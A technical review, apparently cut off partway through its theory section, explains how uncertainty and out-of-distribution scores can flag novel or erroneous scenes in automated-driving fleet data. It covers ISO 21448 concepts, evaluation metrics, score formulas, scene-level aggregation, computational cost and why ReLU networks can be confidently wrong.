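# Uncertainty and out-of-distribution scores as signals for finding novel driving scenes

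## What fleets are looking for, and how a flag is judged

Automated vehicles and many driver-assistance systems use neural networks to recognise what is around them. These programs learn from labelled examples, here images and other sensor data in which people have marked the cars, pedestrians and lanes. Most of their mistakes go unnoticed because the vehicle simply drives on. To correct these mistakes, developers must first find them in recordings far too long for anyone to watch, so they use automatic scores for the first sorting.

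An uncertainty score is a number, computed from a model's outputs, that should rise when the prediction is unreliable. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score should rise when the input is unlike the model's training data, whether or not the prediction is wrong. When a score crosses a chosen threshold, the system flags the scene, which means it keeps the scene, uploads it or sends it to a reviewer. Flags are less useful when many of the model's mistakes don't raise the score, or when many flagged scenes turn out to be harmless.

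### What perception puts out, and what a fleet can keep

Perception software turns camera images, radar returns and lidar points (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the surroundings. An object detector draws a box around each object and assigns it a class, such as pedestrian or truck, with a confidence value. A segmentation network labels every pixel as road, pavement, vegetation and so on. A tracker links the boxes in successive frames into tracks. The planning software can use these tracks to estimate how fast a cyclist is moving and where she will be in two seconds.

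Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four ways a detector's output can be wrong: it can miss an object, report one that isn't there, give the wrong class or give the wrong size. Here, "perception error" also covers wrong positions and wrongly labelled regions. Nobody can check for these errors directly on the road, because the vehicle has no ground truth to compare with its output. Cheng and colleagues explain that developers have to infer them from disagreement with another sensor, physical implausibility, inconsistency over time or the inner workings of the network.

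Fleets also have to be selective about what they record. According to *Behavior Forests* (2024), a car with cameras, radar and lidar can generate up to 40 gigabytes per second, which is 144 terabytes an hour. Waymo (2026), which runs a driverless taxi service, reported in February that it had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles and was adding millions more every week. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Big Data to Fast Data* that common situations are massively overrepresented in driving data, so recording everything mainly adds redundancy, at high transmission and storage costs. Customers' cars face further restrictions. In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) list limited sensors, storage and bandwidth, and the protection of personal data.

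Much of the selection therefore has to happen in the vehicle as it drives. Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner (2026), in *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training*, built a framework for this and tried it with three simple rules. One responds to a rough road surface, another to braking in the dark, and the last keeps a frame when a detector finds a person or a bicycle with enough confidence. If the detector misses the only pedestrian in a frame, the last rule loses that frame. Automated review can also start from the driving itself. In August, Waymo (2026) described a "Critic" that searches the millions of miles driven on roads each week for undesirable driving, but such a reviewer is unlikely to catch a perception error that did not change the driving.

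### The unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448

The safety standard closest to this search is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which the International Organization for Standardization published in June 2022. It covers dangerous behaviour that occurs when nothing in the vehicle has failed, for example because the system cannot perceive its environment correctly. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. A second edition of ISO 21448 was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

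ISO (2022) defines a functional insufficiency as a gap in the specification, or a limit of technical capability, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition activates it. For example, the specification may omit an uncommon road sign, or a sensor's range may be too short. The activating condition is called the triggering condition, defined as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake.

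An ordinary scene can expose a flaw in a driving system. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, describe a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curves. On a straight road the system works as intended despite this limitation. When a slower car appears ahead in a bend, however, the radar detects it late, and the vehicle brakes too late and hits it.

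ISO sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios one by one and modify the function until the risk is acceptable. For the unknown hazardous ones, they can only use test results to argue statistically that the remaining risk is low enough. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of each area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk; one common and deadly scenario may carry more risk than a thousand rare and mild ones. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard also gives no way to measure how large the hazardous set is. A fleet operator can therefore count the hazards found so far but can't calculate what share of the total they make up.

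A fleet search targets the unknown hazardous area. If developers know a hazardous scenario, they can describe it and write a rule that collects more examples, much like the rule for braking in the dark. They cannot describe an unknown scenario, so they need a signal that works without a description. Some such signals come from events. The standard requires a field-monitoring process after release, and an onboard monitor can capture emergency reactions, unexpected takeovers by the driver and cases in which the vehicle ended the trip in a safe state. Uncertainty and OOD scores might also mark scenes in which the weakness was present but luck, or an empty road, prevented an event. A reviewer who looks at such a scene moves it into one of the known areas.

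A scenario can also be unknown without containing a strange object. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that an unknown critical scenario can come from a new factor or from a new combination of familiar ones. For example, heavy rain, glare and a sudden cut-in may each be well covered even though the combination of all three is not covered at all.

### Novelty, error and hazard

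Discussions of fleet data often merge three questions about a scene, though the answers vary almost independently. The first is whether the scene is novel, meaning that its content or conditions are absent or very rare in the training data. The second is whether the perception output is wrong. The third is whether the error, if there is one, is hazardous, meaning that it could lead the vehicle to behave dangerously in that scene.

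| Scene | Novel? | Perception error? | Hazardous error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carnival float ahead, boxed as a vehicle with the right size and position | Yes | No | No |
| A dog crossing the road, labelled as road surface by a network with no class for animals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unusual sculpture in a front garden, labelled as a pole | Yes | Yes | No |
| An ordinary pedestrian stepping off the kerb in daylight, missed | No | Yes | Yes |
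| A parked car missed far down a side street that the vehicle will not enter | No | Yes | No |

The dog is a variant of a case in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for catching perception failures during operation. A network trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of labelled street images, has no category for dogs, so any label it gives to those pixels is wrong. Novelty and error coincide here, and much of the research in effect treats this as the normal case, since it tests whether a monitor can recognise unfamiliar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues object that unfamiliar data are not always dangerous and familiar data are not always safe, and they want monitors to be judged by the wrong predictions they catch. The float and the pedestrian illustrate the problem, because an OOD score that works perfectly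 flags only the float.

An uncertainty score is the more natural tool for finding the missed pedestrian, provided the score rises. If it stays low, the miss is a confident error, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag a lot of ordinary driving.

Hazard depends on things that are not in the perception network's input. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian who is crossing the road with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which might not change the vehicle's behaviour. They also cite work by Dreossi and colleagues in which an obstacle detector's errors were a threat only at certain speeds and distances to other vehicles. Missing a car can thus be harmless at walking pace and lethal at 100 km/h, even when the image and its score are the same. A flagged scene that contains no hazardous error is a benign flag. The float, the sculpture and the parked car would all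 be benign flags, although a developer may still want the float as training material.

Perception scores cannot be expected to reach another part of the unknown hazardous area, which comes from the planner. Conrad and Schildbach assumed that a trajectory planner's map and list of surrounding objects were complete and correct, and still found insufficiencies in the planner. For instance, it did not account for the lane that German drivers must open for ambulances in a traffic jam.

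### Live warning and data filter

A fleet can use a score live, as a warning that changes how the vehicle drives, or afterwards, to sort the data. Ferreira and colleagues find few good responses to a live warning. A simpler controller that does not need the doubtful perception is hard to design, handing over to a human is dangerous when the reaction has to be fast, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

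False alarms are therefore a safety problem in their own right, and the braking example in ISO 21448 gives an idea of how few are tolerable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through it. Unintended braking by the system must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Let A be that acceptable rate per kilometre and α the accepted probability that a system worse than A passes the test by luck. The distance that test vehicles must then cover without a single false intervention is

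τ = −ln(α) / A.

For α = 0.05, this distance is about three times the average distance between human rear-end collisions, and the test fails if a single false alarm occurs along the way.

A live warning also has to be quick. Cheng and colleagues consider how far a car travels between a perception error and its detection when the perception module runs at ten frames per second. At 100 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres per frame, or about 14 metres if the monitor waits five frames to be sure.

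When used as a data filter, the score only determines what to keep for later study. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of good frames. At ten frames per second, that makes 360 false flags an hour, or one every ten seconds, which is too many for a signal that operates the brakes. As a filter, the same signal reduces the hour's 144 terabytes to about 1.4, and its mistakes take up storage and reviewers' time. These mistakes still matter because the labelling budget (the number of scenes, boxes or object tracks that people can label) is fixed, and each benign flag uses some of it. But they don't hurt anyone, and the filter can run slowly and use frames recorded after the event.

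Chance misses also matter less for a filter, because a fleet that drives millions of miles a week will probably meet a similar scene again, and one capture may be enough to make the scenario known. More driving does not help when a score is low for a whole type of error, because every car in the fleet will miss it every time. Filters can also keep flagging scenes that are no longer new, such as the fiftieth carnival float of the week. Reis and colleagues observe that most novelty triggers compare the scene with a fixed representation of past data, which changes only when developers retrain and redeploy the model.

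### Measuring a score

To measure how well a score works, people label a set of frames and compare the labels with the flags. In the invented example below, they labelled 1,000 frames and found a perception error in 100. Each row shows what the score flags at one threshold.

| Threshold | Flagged, of the 100 frames with an error | Flagged, of the 900 without | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate |
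|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 45 | 60% | 57% | 5% |
| Middle | 80 | 180 | 80% | 31% | 20% |
| Loose | 95 | 450 | 95% | 17% | 50% |

At the middle threshold, the score flags 260 frames, made up of 80 of the 100 frames with an error and 180 of the 900 without one. Recall is the share of target cases, here the frames with an error, that the score flags, which is 80%. Precision is the share of flagged frames that are target cases, which is 31%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-target frames that the score flags, which is 20%. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false, which is 69%. Unlike recall and the false alarm rate, precision also depends on how common errors are in the data.

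Each threshold gives different numbers, so researchers often summarise them with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve shows recall against the false alarm rate across all thresholds. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen frame with an error has a higher score than a randomly chosen frame without one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Joining the three points of the example with straight lines, from zero flags to all frames flagged, gives an AUROC of 0.87.

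FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold where recall reaches 95%. In the example it is 50%, so finding 95% of the errors with this score means flagging half of all the good frames, even though the AUROC is 0.87. Ferreira and colleagues also list recall at the threshold where 95% of valid inputs pass without a flag, which is 60% here. This second measure is more useful for judging a live warning, but even a 5% false alarm rate is far too high for braking.

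All of these measures depend on what counts as a target. Ferreira and colleagues note that researchers can turn a test of novelty detection into a test of error detection by changing only the labels. Researchers could also count only hazardous errors as targets. Suppose 10 of the 100 frames with an error contain a hazardous one, and the middle threshold catches 7 of them. Recall is then 70%, not much lower than before, but precision falls from 31% to under 3%, because only 7 of the 260 flagged frames contain a hazardous error.

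## How uncertainty and out-of-distribution scores are computed

The scores that need the least computation reuse numbers that a perception network already produces. Others compare several predictions for the same image, measure how far the image lies from the training data, or come from a network trained to output its own uncertainty. A toy network that classifies each object as a car, cyclist or pedestrian can illustrate most of these scores.

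### One prediction from one network

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw number z_k for each class k, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest softmax probability p_k. This maximum softmax probability is low when no class stands out, so the uncertainty score is 1 − max p_k. For example, the output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) scores 0.02, and (0.5, 0.5, 0) scores 0.5.

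Entropy takes all the classes into account:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and a class with zero probability adds nothing to it. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and its maximum for three classes is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely. Brust, Käding and Denzler (2018), in *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection*, used a margin score instead, (1 − (p₁ − p₂))², where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. This score depends only on the gap between those two probabilities and rises as the gap narrows.

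Many detectors treat each class at each position in the image as a separate yes-or-no question. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at NVIDIA for choosing which driving images people should label. One of its scores is the entropy of each yes-or-no answer, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the detector gives the class. The entropy peaks at 0.69 nats when p = 0.5. If the detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01 at some position, the entropy there is 0.06 nats, whether the position contains a pedestrian or empty road.

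Softmax also throws away the overall size of the logits. The logits (10, 5, 5) and (2, −3, −3) both give the first class a probability of 0.99, because only the differences between logits matter. The energy score keeps the size:

E(x) = −T ln Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. With T = 1, the two examples have energies of −10.0 and −2.0. Training tends to produce large logits for familiar inputs, so a higher energy should indicate an unfamiliar one, and researchers use energy mainly as an OOD score. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) point out in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that scores of this kind are easy to deploy because they need no access to the training data, but that they ignore how the network represents that data internally.

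*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, notes that a detector's confidence value covers an object's class and existence but not the accuracy of its box. For example, a detector can give a truck a confidence of 0.95 even if the box ends two metres short of the rear bumper.

### Several predictions for the same image

A deep ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several copies of the same network. Developers train the copies on the same data, but start each from different random weights and shuffle the data differently. All the copies then process the same image. They should agree when the training data determine the answer and disagree when the data leave it open, because they started from different weights.

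Monte Carlo dropout gets repeated predictions from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step to keep the network from fitting the training set too closely. Developers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same image through the network many times, each time with different units switched off. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) applied both methods to a network that steers a simulated car. They used the mean of the predicted steering angles as the prediction and the variance as the uncertainty score.

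An advantage of dropout is that it can work on an existing network. However, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that random masks are a crude way of generating alternative versions of the network. The method often underestimates the uncertainty that comes from missing data, and its results depend on the dropout rate. Raising the rate is not a simple fix. Grewal and colleagues discarded models with rates above 0.40 because they could not complete a lap in the simulator. A third way to obtain repeated predictions is test-time augmentation, which changes the image instead of the network, for instance by rescaling it, and compares the predictions for the altered copies.

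The software first has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. Yang and colleagues put two boxes in one cluster if they have the same class and the area they share exceeds 70% of the area they cover together. The final box is a weighted average of the boxes in the cluster, and the covariance of those boxes measures how uncertain the final box's edges are. The final confidence is the highest confidence in the cluster multiplied by the share of predictions that include the object. If three of five predictions include a cyclist and the highest confidence is 0.9, the final confidence is 0.9 × 3/5 = 0.54.

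Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, a Waymo study, use a simpler measure for the same purpose. They take the detection score that each ensemble member gives an object, count a missed detection as zero, and compute the variance:

v = (1/M) Σ_m (s_m − s̄)²

Here M is the number of members, s_m is the score from member m and s̄ is the mean. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0 give v = 0.18. If all five members miss the object, there is no box to cluster and no disagreement to measure, so neither method indicates any uncertainty.

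### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Disagreement helps separate two reasons for an uncertain prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, so more training data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and adding more can reduce it. Jiang and colleagues call the corresponding objects "hard" and "rare". A car is hard if it is behind a hedge and returns only a few lidar points, while an oddly shaped vehicle can be rare even in plain view. The rare vehicle would be more useful to a fleet collecting training data.

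For an ensemble of classifiers, the usual way to separate the two starts from the average prediction p̄ = (1/M) Σ_m p⁽ᵐ⁾. Its entropy is the total uncertainty, and it splits exactly into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p⁽ᵐ⁾) + MI

The first part is the expected entropy, the average of the members' entropies, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder is the mutual information (MI). It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree more, so it estimates epistemic uncertainty. The same formula works for Monte Carlo dropout, with each pass treated as a member.

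Three outcomes with four members illustrate the split. All values except the probabilities are in nats.

| Members' predictions (car, cyclist, pedestrian) | 1 − highest average probability | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four: (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two: (1, 0, 0); two: (0, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| All four: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), but the object is a pedestrian | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

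In the top row, every member's prediction is uncertain. The object might be a distant shape mostly hidden by a van, and training on a label for it would improve the network little. In the middle row, the members make confident but conflicting predictions, so half of them must be wrong. This might happen with an enclosed cargo bicycle, if the training set contained none. Total entropy is the same in both cases because the average prediction is the same. Mutual information is higher in the middle row because the members disagree, so it suits a search for useful training data.

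The bottom row shows a confident error, with a total entropy of 0.11 and mutual information of 0. A correct prediction with the same probabilities would have the same scores, so no threshold on any of them could flag the pedestrian without also flagging every correctly recognised car with the same output. Ensemble members can share a mistake because they share their architecture and training data, and a network can also be confidently wrong for more general reasons.

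The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" therefore need some care, because mutual information measures disagreement among the particular networks that were trained. If those networks would agree even when data was missing, a value of zero is not evidence that more data would not help.

### Distance from the training data

Another group of scores ignores the probabilities and compares the input with the training set. Most of them compare features, the list of numbers h(x) that the network computes just before its final layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, this list has 2,048 entries. Images with similar content tend to have similar features, so distances between features reflect differences in content better than distances between pixels do.

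The Mahalanobis score summarises each class by the mean μ_c of its training features, and the spread around the means by a covariance matrix Σ. For a new input, it finds the closest class:

d(x) = min_c √[(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)]

The inverse covariance rescales distance by how much the training data vary in each direction. Suppose the features of cars have a standard deviation of 4 in one direction, perhaps related to colour, and 1 in another. A new object 4 units from the mean scores 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. Pasarkar and Dieng describe later versions that also subtract a score for the whole dataset, or first scale all feature vectors to the same length. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which may not hold for every network.

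A nearest-neighbour score avoids that assumption. Developers store the features of the training images, and the score is the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest of them:

s(x) = ‖h(x) − h₍ₖ₎‖

Using the k-th neighbour instead of the closest one prevents a single odd training image from making a strange input look familiar. However, the software has to search the stored features for every new input. Pasarkar and Dieng's own score reduces this work by measuring how much the new input would increase the diversity of a class's features, which requires only the main direction of variation in each class.

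A normalising flow estimates how densely the training data fill the space around an input. It is a network f that transforms features x into a new list of numbers z = f(x), and that can be run backwards without loss. During training, it learns to transform the data so that z follows a simple Gaussian distribution, whose density p(z) is easy to calculate. The density of the original features is then

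log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det dz/dx|

The determinant corrects for stretching. If f maps the neighbourhood of x to a region twice as large, the training data are twice as dense around x as around z, so the formula adds log 2.

In Waymo's version, Jiang and colleagues first run a 3D detector and cut out the part of its feature map inside each predicted box. They reduce those features to their most important directions, rescale them and train the flow on them. The score for an object is −log p(x), so rare objects score high. Earlier researchers had trained flows on raw images and found that these sometimes assigned higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to flows learning how neighbouring pixels relate instead of what the image contains. Using features largely avoids the problem. But the method needs a predicted box, so it cannot score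 an object that the detector missed.

An autoencoder works on the image itself. It compresses the image into a short list of numbers and tries to rebuild it from them. Developers train it to minimise the average squared difference between the n original pixel values xᵢ and the rebuilt values x̂ᵢ:

e(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

An autoencoder trained on sunny roads should reconstruct sunny roads well and snow badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as an OOD score. Grewal and colleagues used an existing monitor of this type, SelfOracle, for comparison. They identify its main weakness as having only the training set in common with the driving network, so it produces the same score whether that network is good or badly trained. The score is purely an OOD score and does not rise when the detector misses an ordinary pedestrian in daylight.

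### Networks trained to output uncertainty

Evidential learning aims to provide epistemic uncertainty from a single pass. Durasov, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation for 3D Object Detection via Evidential Learning*, applied it to detectors that divide the ground around the car into a grid of cells. An ordinary detector of this type outputs, for each cell and class, the probability that an object has its centre there. Theirs outputs two numbers, a and b, and converts them into evidence for an object (α) and against it (β):

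α = ln(1 + eᵃ) + 1 and β = ln(1 + eᵇ) + 1

The probability and the uncertainty are then

p = α / (α + β) and u = 1 / (α + β)

With α = β = 2, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.25. With α = β = 50, the probability is still 0.5, but the uncertainty falls to 0.01. α and β should be small where the training data contained little that resembles the input, and large where it contained many similar inputs with both outcomes. A standard probability output would be 0.5 in both cases.

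The network has to learn when to produce little evidence. Durasov and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes evidence for the wrong answer towards its minimum. The penalty applies only to labelled training examples, so it doesn't guarantee low evidence for an object unlike any of them.

When an object must belong to exactly one of K classes, the network outputs one evidence value e_k per class, and the uncertainty is K / Σ_k (e_k + 1). This equals 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that producing labels and evidence from one shared output layer drastically reduced segmentation accuracy, so it used a separate output branch for the uncertainty. This keeps the labels accurate, but the uncertainty comes from a different part of the network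 than the labels it is supposed to assess.

Developers can also train a second network to predict the failures of the first. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys several such systems, which learn from examples in which the main network succeeded or failed. In principle, they can catch an error that the main network makes with high confidence if it resembles one in the examples, but no examples exist yet for an unknown type of error. The survey also covers checks for consistency over time and between sensors, which do not rely on the network's own uncertainty.

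### From boxes and pixels to one score per scene

All of these formulas score an object, a pixel or a grid cell, but a fleet operator has to decide whether to keep a whole scene. The operator must therefore combine thousands of values into one, and the method used can matter as much as the choice of score. In the invented frames below, each box has an uncertainty between 0 and 1, and the last column counts the boxes above 0.5.

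| Frame | Maximum | Mean | Sum | Count above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten boxes: nine at 0.1, and a half-hidden child at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Ten boxes: nine at 0.1, and a reflection in a shop window at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Busy junction: 40 boxes at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 0 |
| One pedestrian, whom the detector misses; no boxes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum gives the frame with the child a high score, but it depends on only one box, so the reflection ranks even higher. It also doesn't reflect whether the frame contains one uncertain object or twenty. With the mean, nine easy boxes dilute the child's score, and the busy junction ranks above both other frames with boxes. The sum favors the junction even more. *Evaluating Zero-cost Active Learning for Object Detection* (2022) notes that a preference for crowded images can be reasonable, since they are often harder,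 but that it passes over objects that usually appear alone. A count ignores small uncertainties and treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same.

Experiments at NVIDIA suggest how large this bias can be. When Haussmann and colleagues ranked images by mutual information, selecting by the average score produced 6.03 million boxes to label and selecting by the maximum produced 4.77 million, compared with 3.70 million for random selection. Their average covers every position in the image, most of which are empty, so it behaves much like a sum. However, a score based on gradients produced more boxes with the maximum than with the average.

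Scores with different units must be normalized before they can be compared. For example, a box edge can be uncertain by any number of pixels, whereas class entropy has a fixed upper limit. *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection via Probabilistic Modeling* (2021) subtracts the mean from each type of uncertainty, divides by its standard deviation, and then takes the maximum over the objects in the image. In its tests, taking the maximum worked better than averaging.

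No rule for combining box scores works for the last frame in the table, because it has no detections. Brust and colleagues assign zero to such an image, which places it at the end of the queue for labelling. *Towards Rapid Prototyping and Comparability in Active Learning for Deep Object Detection* (2022) describes a related problem, which is that detectors delete boxes below a confidence threshold before uncertainty is calculated. If the threshold is 0.5 and the detector gives a pedestrian 0.45, the most uncertain object in the frame is left out of the calculation. The mean is also sensitive to this threshold, since a lower one lets in many false boxes.

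Uncertainty can be computed on a grid or pixel map without boxes, but averaging over the whole image dilutes the signal from small objects. Street images in Cityscapes have about 2.1 million pixels, and a distant pedestrian may cover 1,000 of them. If the uncertainty of all those pixels rises from 0 to 1, the mean for the image rises by only 0.0005. Durasov and colleagues use the mean over all grid cells as their scene score. This suits their test, where whole scenes come from a different dataset with different sensors, but it is much less suitable for finding a single strange object.

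In *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining pixel values in ten settings, mostly from medicine and biology. As an OOD score, the mean performed close to random guessing in six of them. It was competitive in the only street-scene setting, where a network trained on video-game images was applied to real streets. Unfamiliarity raised the total uncertainty of the real images, which made them easy to detect with a mean, so this result is little evidence that a mean would detect one unusual object on an otherwise normal road.

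The alternatives Guarino and colleagues examined also have weaknesses. One slides a window across the image and uses the highest average uncertainty within the window as the score. This finds a compact uncertain region, but the window's size determines which objects it favours. Another averages only the pixels above a threshold, and this score can fall when uncertainty rises. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, one region has a value of 0.9 and an equally large region rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the second region enters the average and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.75. Threshold averaging ranked last for detecting unfamiliar images but did well at finding bad segmentations in some settings, where the errors lay along uncertain object boundaries.

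Averaging pixel scores separately for each predicted class was among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar images. This keeps a large road from outweighing a small pedestrian, but if the network labels the pedestrian as road, the pedestrian's pixels count towards the road average. Guarino and colleagues also combined many measures by learning their usual range on familiar images and flagging unusual combinations. This performed well across most settings, but it needs a representative set of familiar images.

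A scene also lasts longer than one frame, so Grewal and colleagues take the highest score in each short window of driving. They then fit a statistical distribution to the scores from normal driving and set the threshold where it should produce a chosen false alarm rate. With one-second windows, a 1% rate means 36 false alarms an hour. The rate holds only while conditions resemble the normal driving used for the fit, so a fleet entering its first winter would get more false alarms.

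### Cost in the vehicle and in the data centre

Computing a softmax or energy score takes almost no extra time, because the network has already computed the logits. An evidential detector needs only twice as many outputs in one layer, and Durasov and colleagues describe its overhead as minimal. Methods that repeat predictions or search the training data can require far more computation. The measurements below come from different networks and hardware, so they are comparable only within each group.

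| Network and hardware | Method | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Street-scene detector, final stage only, A6000 graphics card (Yang and colleagues) | Single prediction | 10.7 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout, five samples at once | 18.4 |
| | Ensemble of five, one after another | 53.4 |
| Small steering network, desktop processor (Grewal and colleagues) | Ensemble of five | 2.5 |
| | Autoencoder | 12.8 |
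| | Monte Carlo dropout, 32 samples | 13.6 |
| | Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout, 128 samples | 46.9 |
| ResNet-50 image classifier, A6000 graphics card (Pasarkar and Dieng) | Logit-based score | 0.59 |
| | Diversity score | 0.78 |
| | Mahalanobis-type score | 64.7 |

In the middle group, dropout is slower than the small ensemble because it needs 32 or more passes per image instead of five. In the top group, both methods make five predictions, but Yang and colleagues processed the dropout samples in parallel and ran the ensemble members one after another. Their ensemble members shared the first stage of the detector, which the timings exclude, so five separate detectors would take longer. Even with this sharing, the ensemble roughly doubled the stored parameters, from 43 to 89 million. GroupEnsemble, their own method, runs five sets of queries through the same final stage,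 which took 18.4 milliseconds and added less than 1% to the parameters.

The computation for the Mahalanobis-type score grows with the number of classes and the square of the number of features. Its high figure reflects the test's 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, which require about 4 billion multiplications per image. A driving network with ten or so classes would need about a hundredth as many, although the vehicle might have to repeat the calculation for every object. Nearest-neighbour search instead needs a lot of memory. Storing 2,048 features for each of the 1.3 million training images in ImageNet, the dataset used in this test, takes about 10 gigabytes at standard precision.

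A car that processes ten frames a second has 100 milliseconds for all its work on each frame, and its hardware is usually much weaker than a workstation's graphics card. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of the Mobileye EyeQ6 Lite, a low-cost chip for basic driver assistance that performs up to 5 trillion simple operations per second. The Jetson Orin Nano, the small computer used in that study, reaches up to 67 trillion. Larger automated-driving computers have more capacity, but many tasks share it. An ensemble is therefore hard to justify for a signal that only selects data. Logit-based and evidential scores fit within these limits more easily.

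Scoring in a data centre doesn't have to finish within 100 milliseconds. Haussmann and colleagues used an ensemble of detectors to select images from a pool of 2 million road images. At the 53.4 milliseconds per image that Yang and colleagues measured, the final stage of a five-member ensemble would need about 30 hours to process such a pool on one graphics card, or about an hour on 30 cards. Storage can be a tighter limit than computing time if developers keep the full output for later analysis. *U-SEG* (2026), a study of uncertainty in segmentation, needed several terabytes for its saved predictions and recommends having more than 100 terabytes.

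Fleets can run a score that needs little compute in the car and an ensemble on the frames that the car uploads. The ensemble can remove many benign frames that the onboard score flagged, but it cannot recover frames that the car discarded. If the onboard score has a recall of 60%, the combined recall cannot exceed 60% unless the car also uploads frames that the score did not select.

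## Theory: why a network can be wrong and confident

A fleet is most likely to miss its network's confident errors, and there are theoretical reasons to expect such errors. Training teaches a network to separate the labelled classes, but nothing in that task makes its output uncertain when an object belongs to none of them or resembles the wrong one. Measuring how common these failures are requires tests on labelled data, because theory can only establish which ones are possible.

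### Confidence far from the training data

Most image networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such a network gives some class a probability close to 1 if an input moves far enough outward in almost any direction.

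The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU is either on or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off, the whole network reduces to one matrix multiplication plus a constant. The patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it, and since there are finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region and stay there. From that point on, the logit of class k is

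f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants of the region. The gap between the class with the largest v_k · x and every other class grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the top probability approaches 1. For example, if v_k · x is 0.5 for a car, 0.3 for a cyclist and 0.1 for a pedestrian, and the constants a_k are zero, the probability of "car" is 0.40 at α = 1, 0.87 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50.

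The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same v_k within a region, which is true of practically any trained network. Dividing the logits by a temperature is a common way to soften overconfident outputs, but it doesn't help here because a larger α cancels it out.

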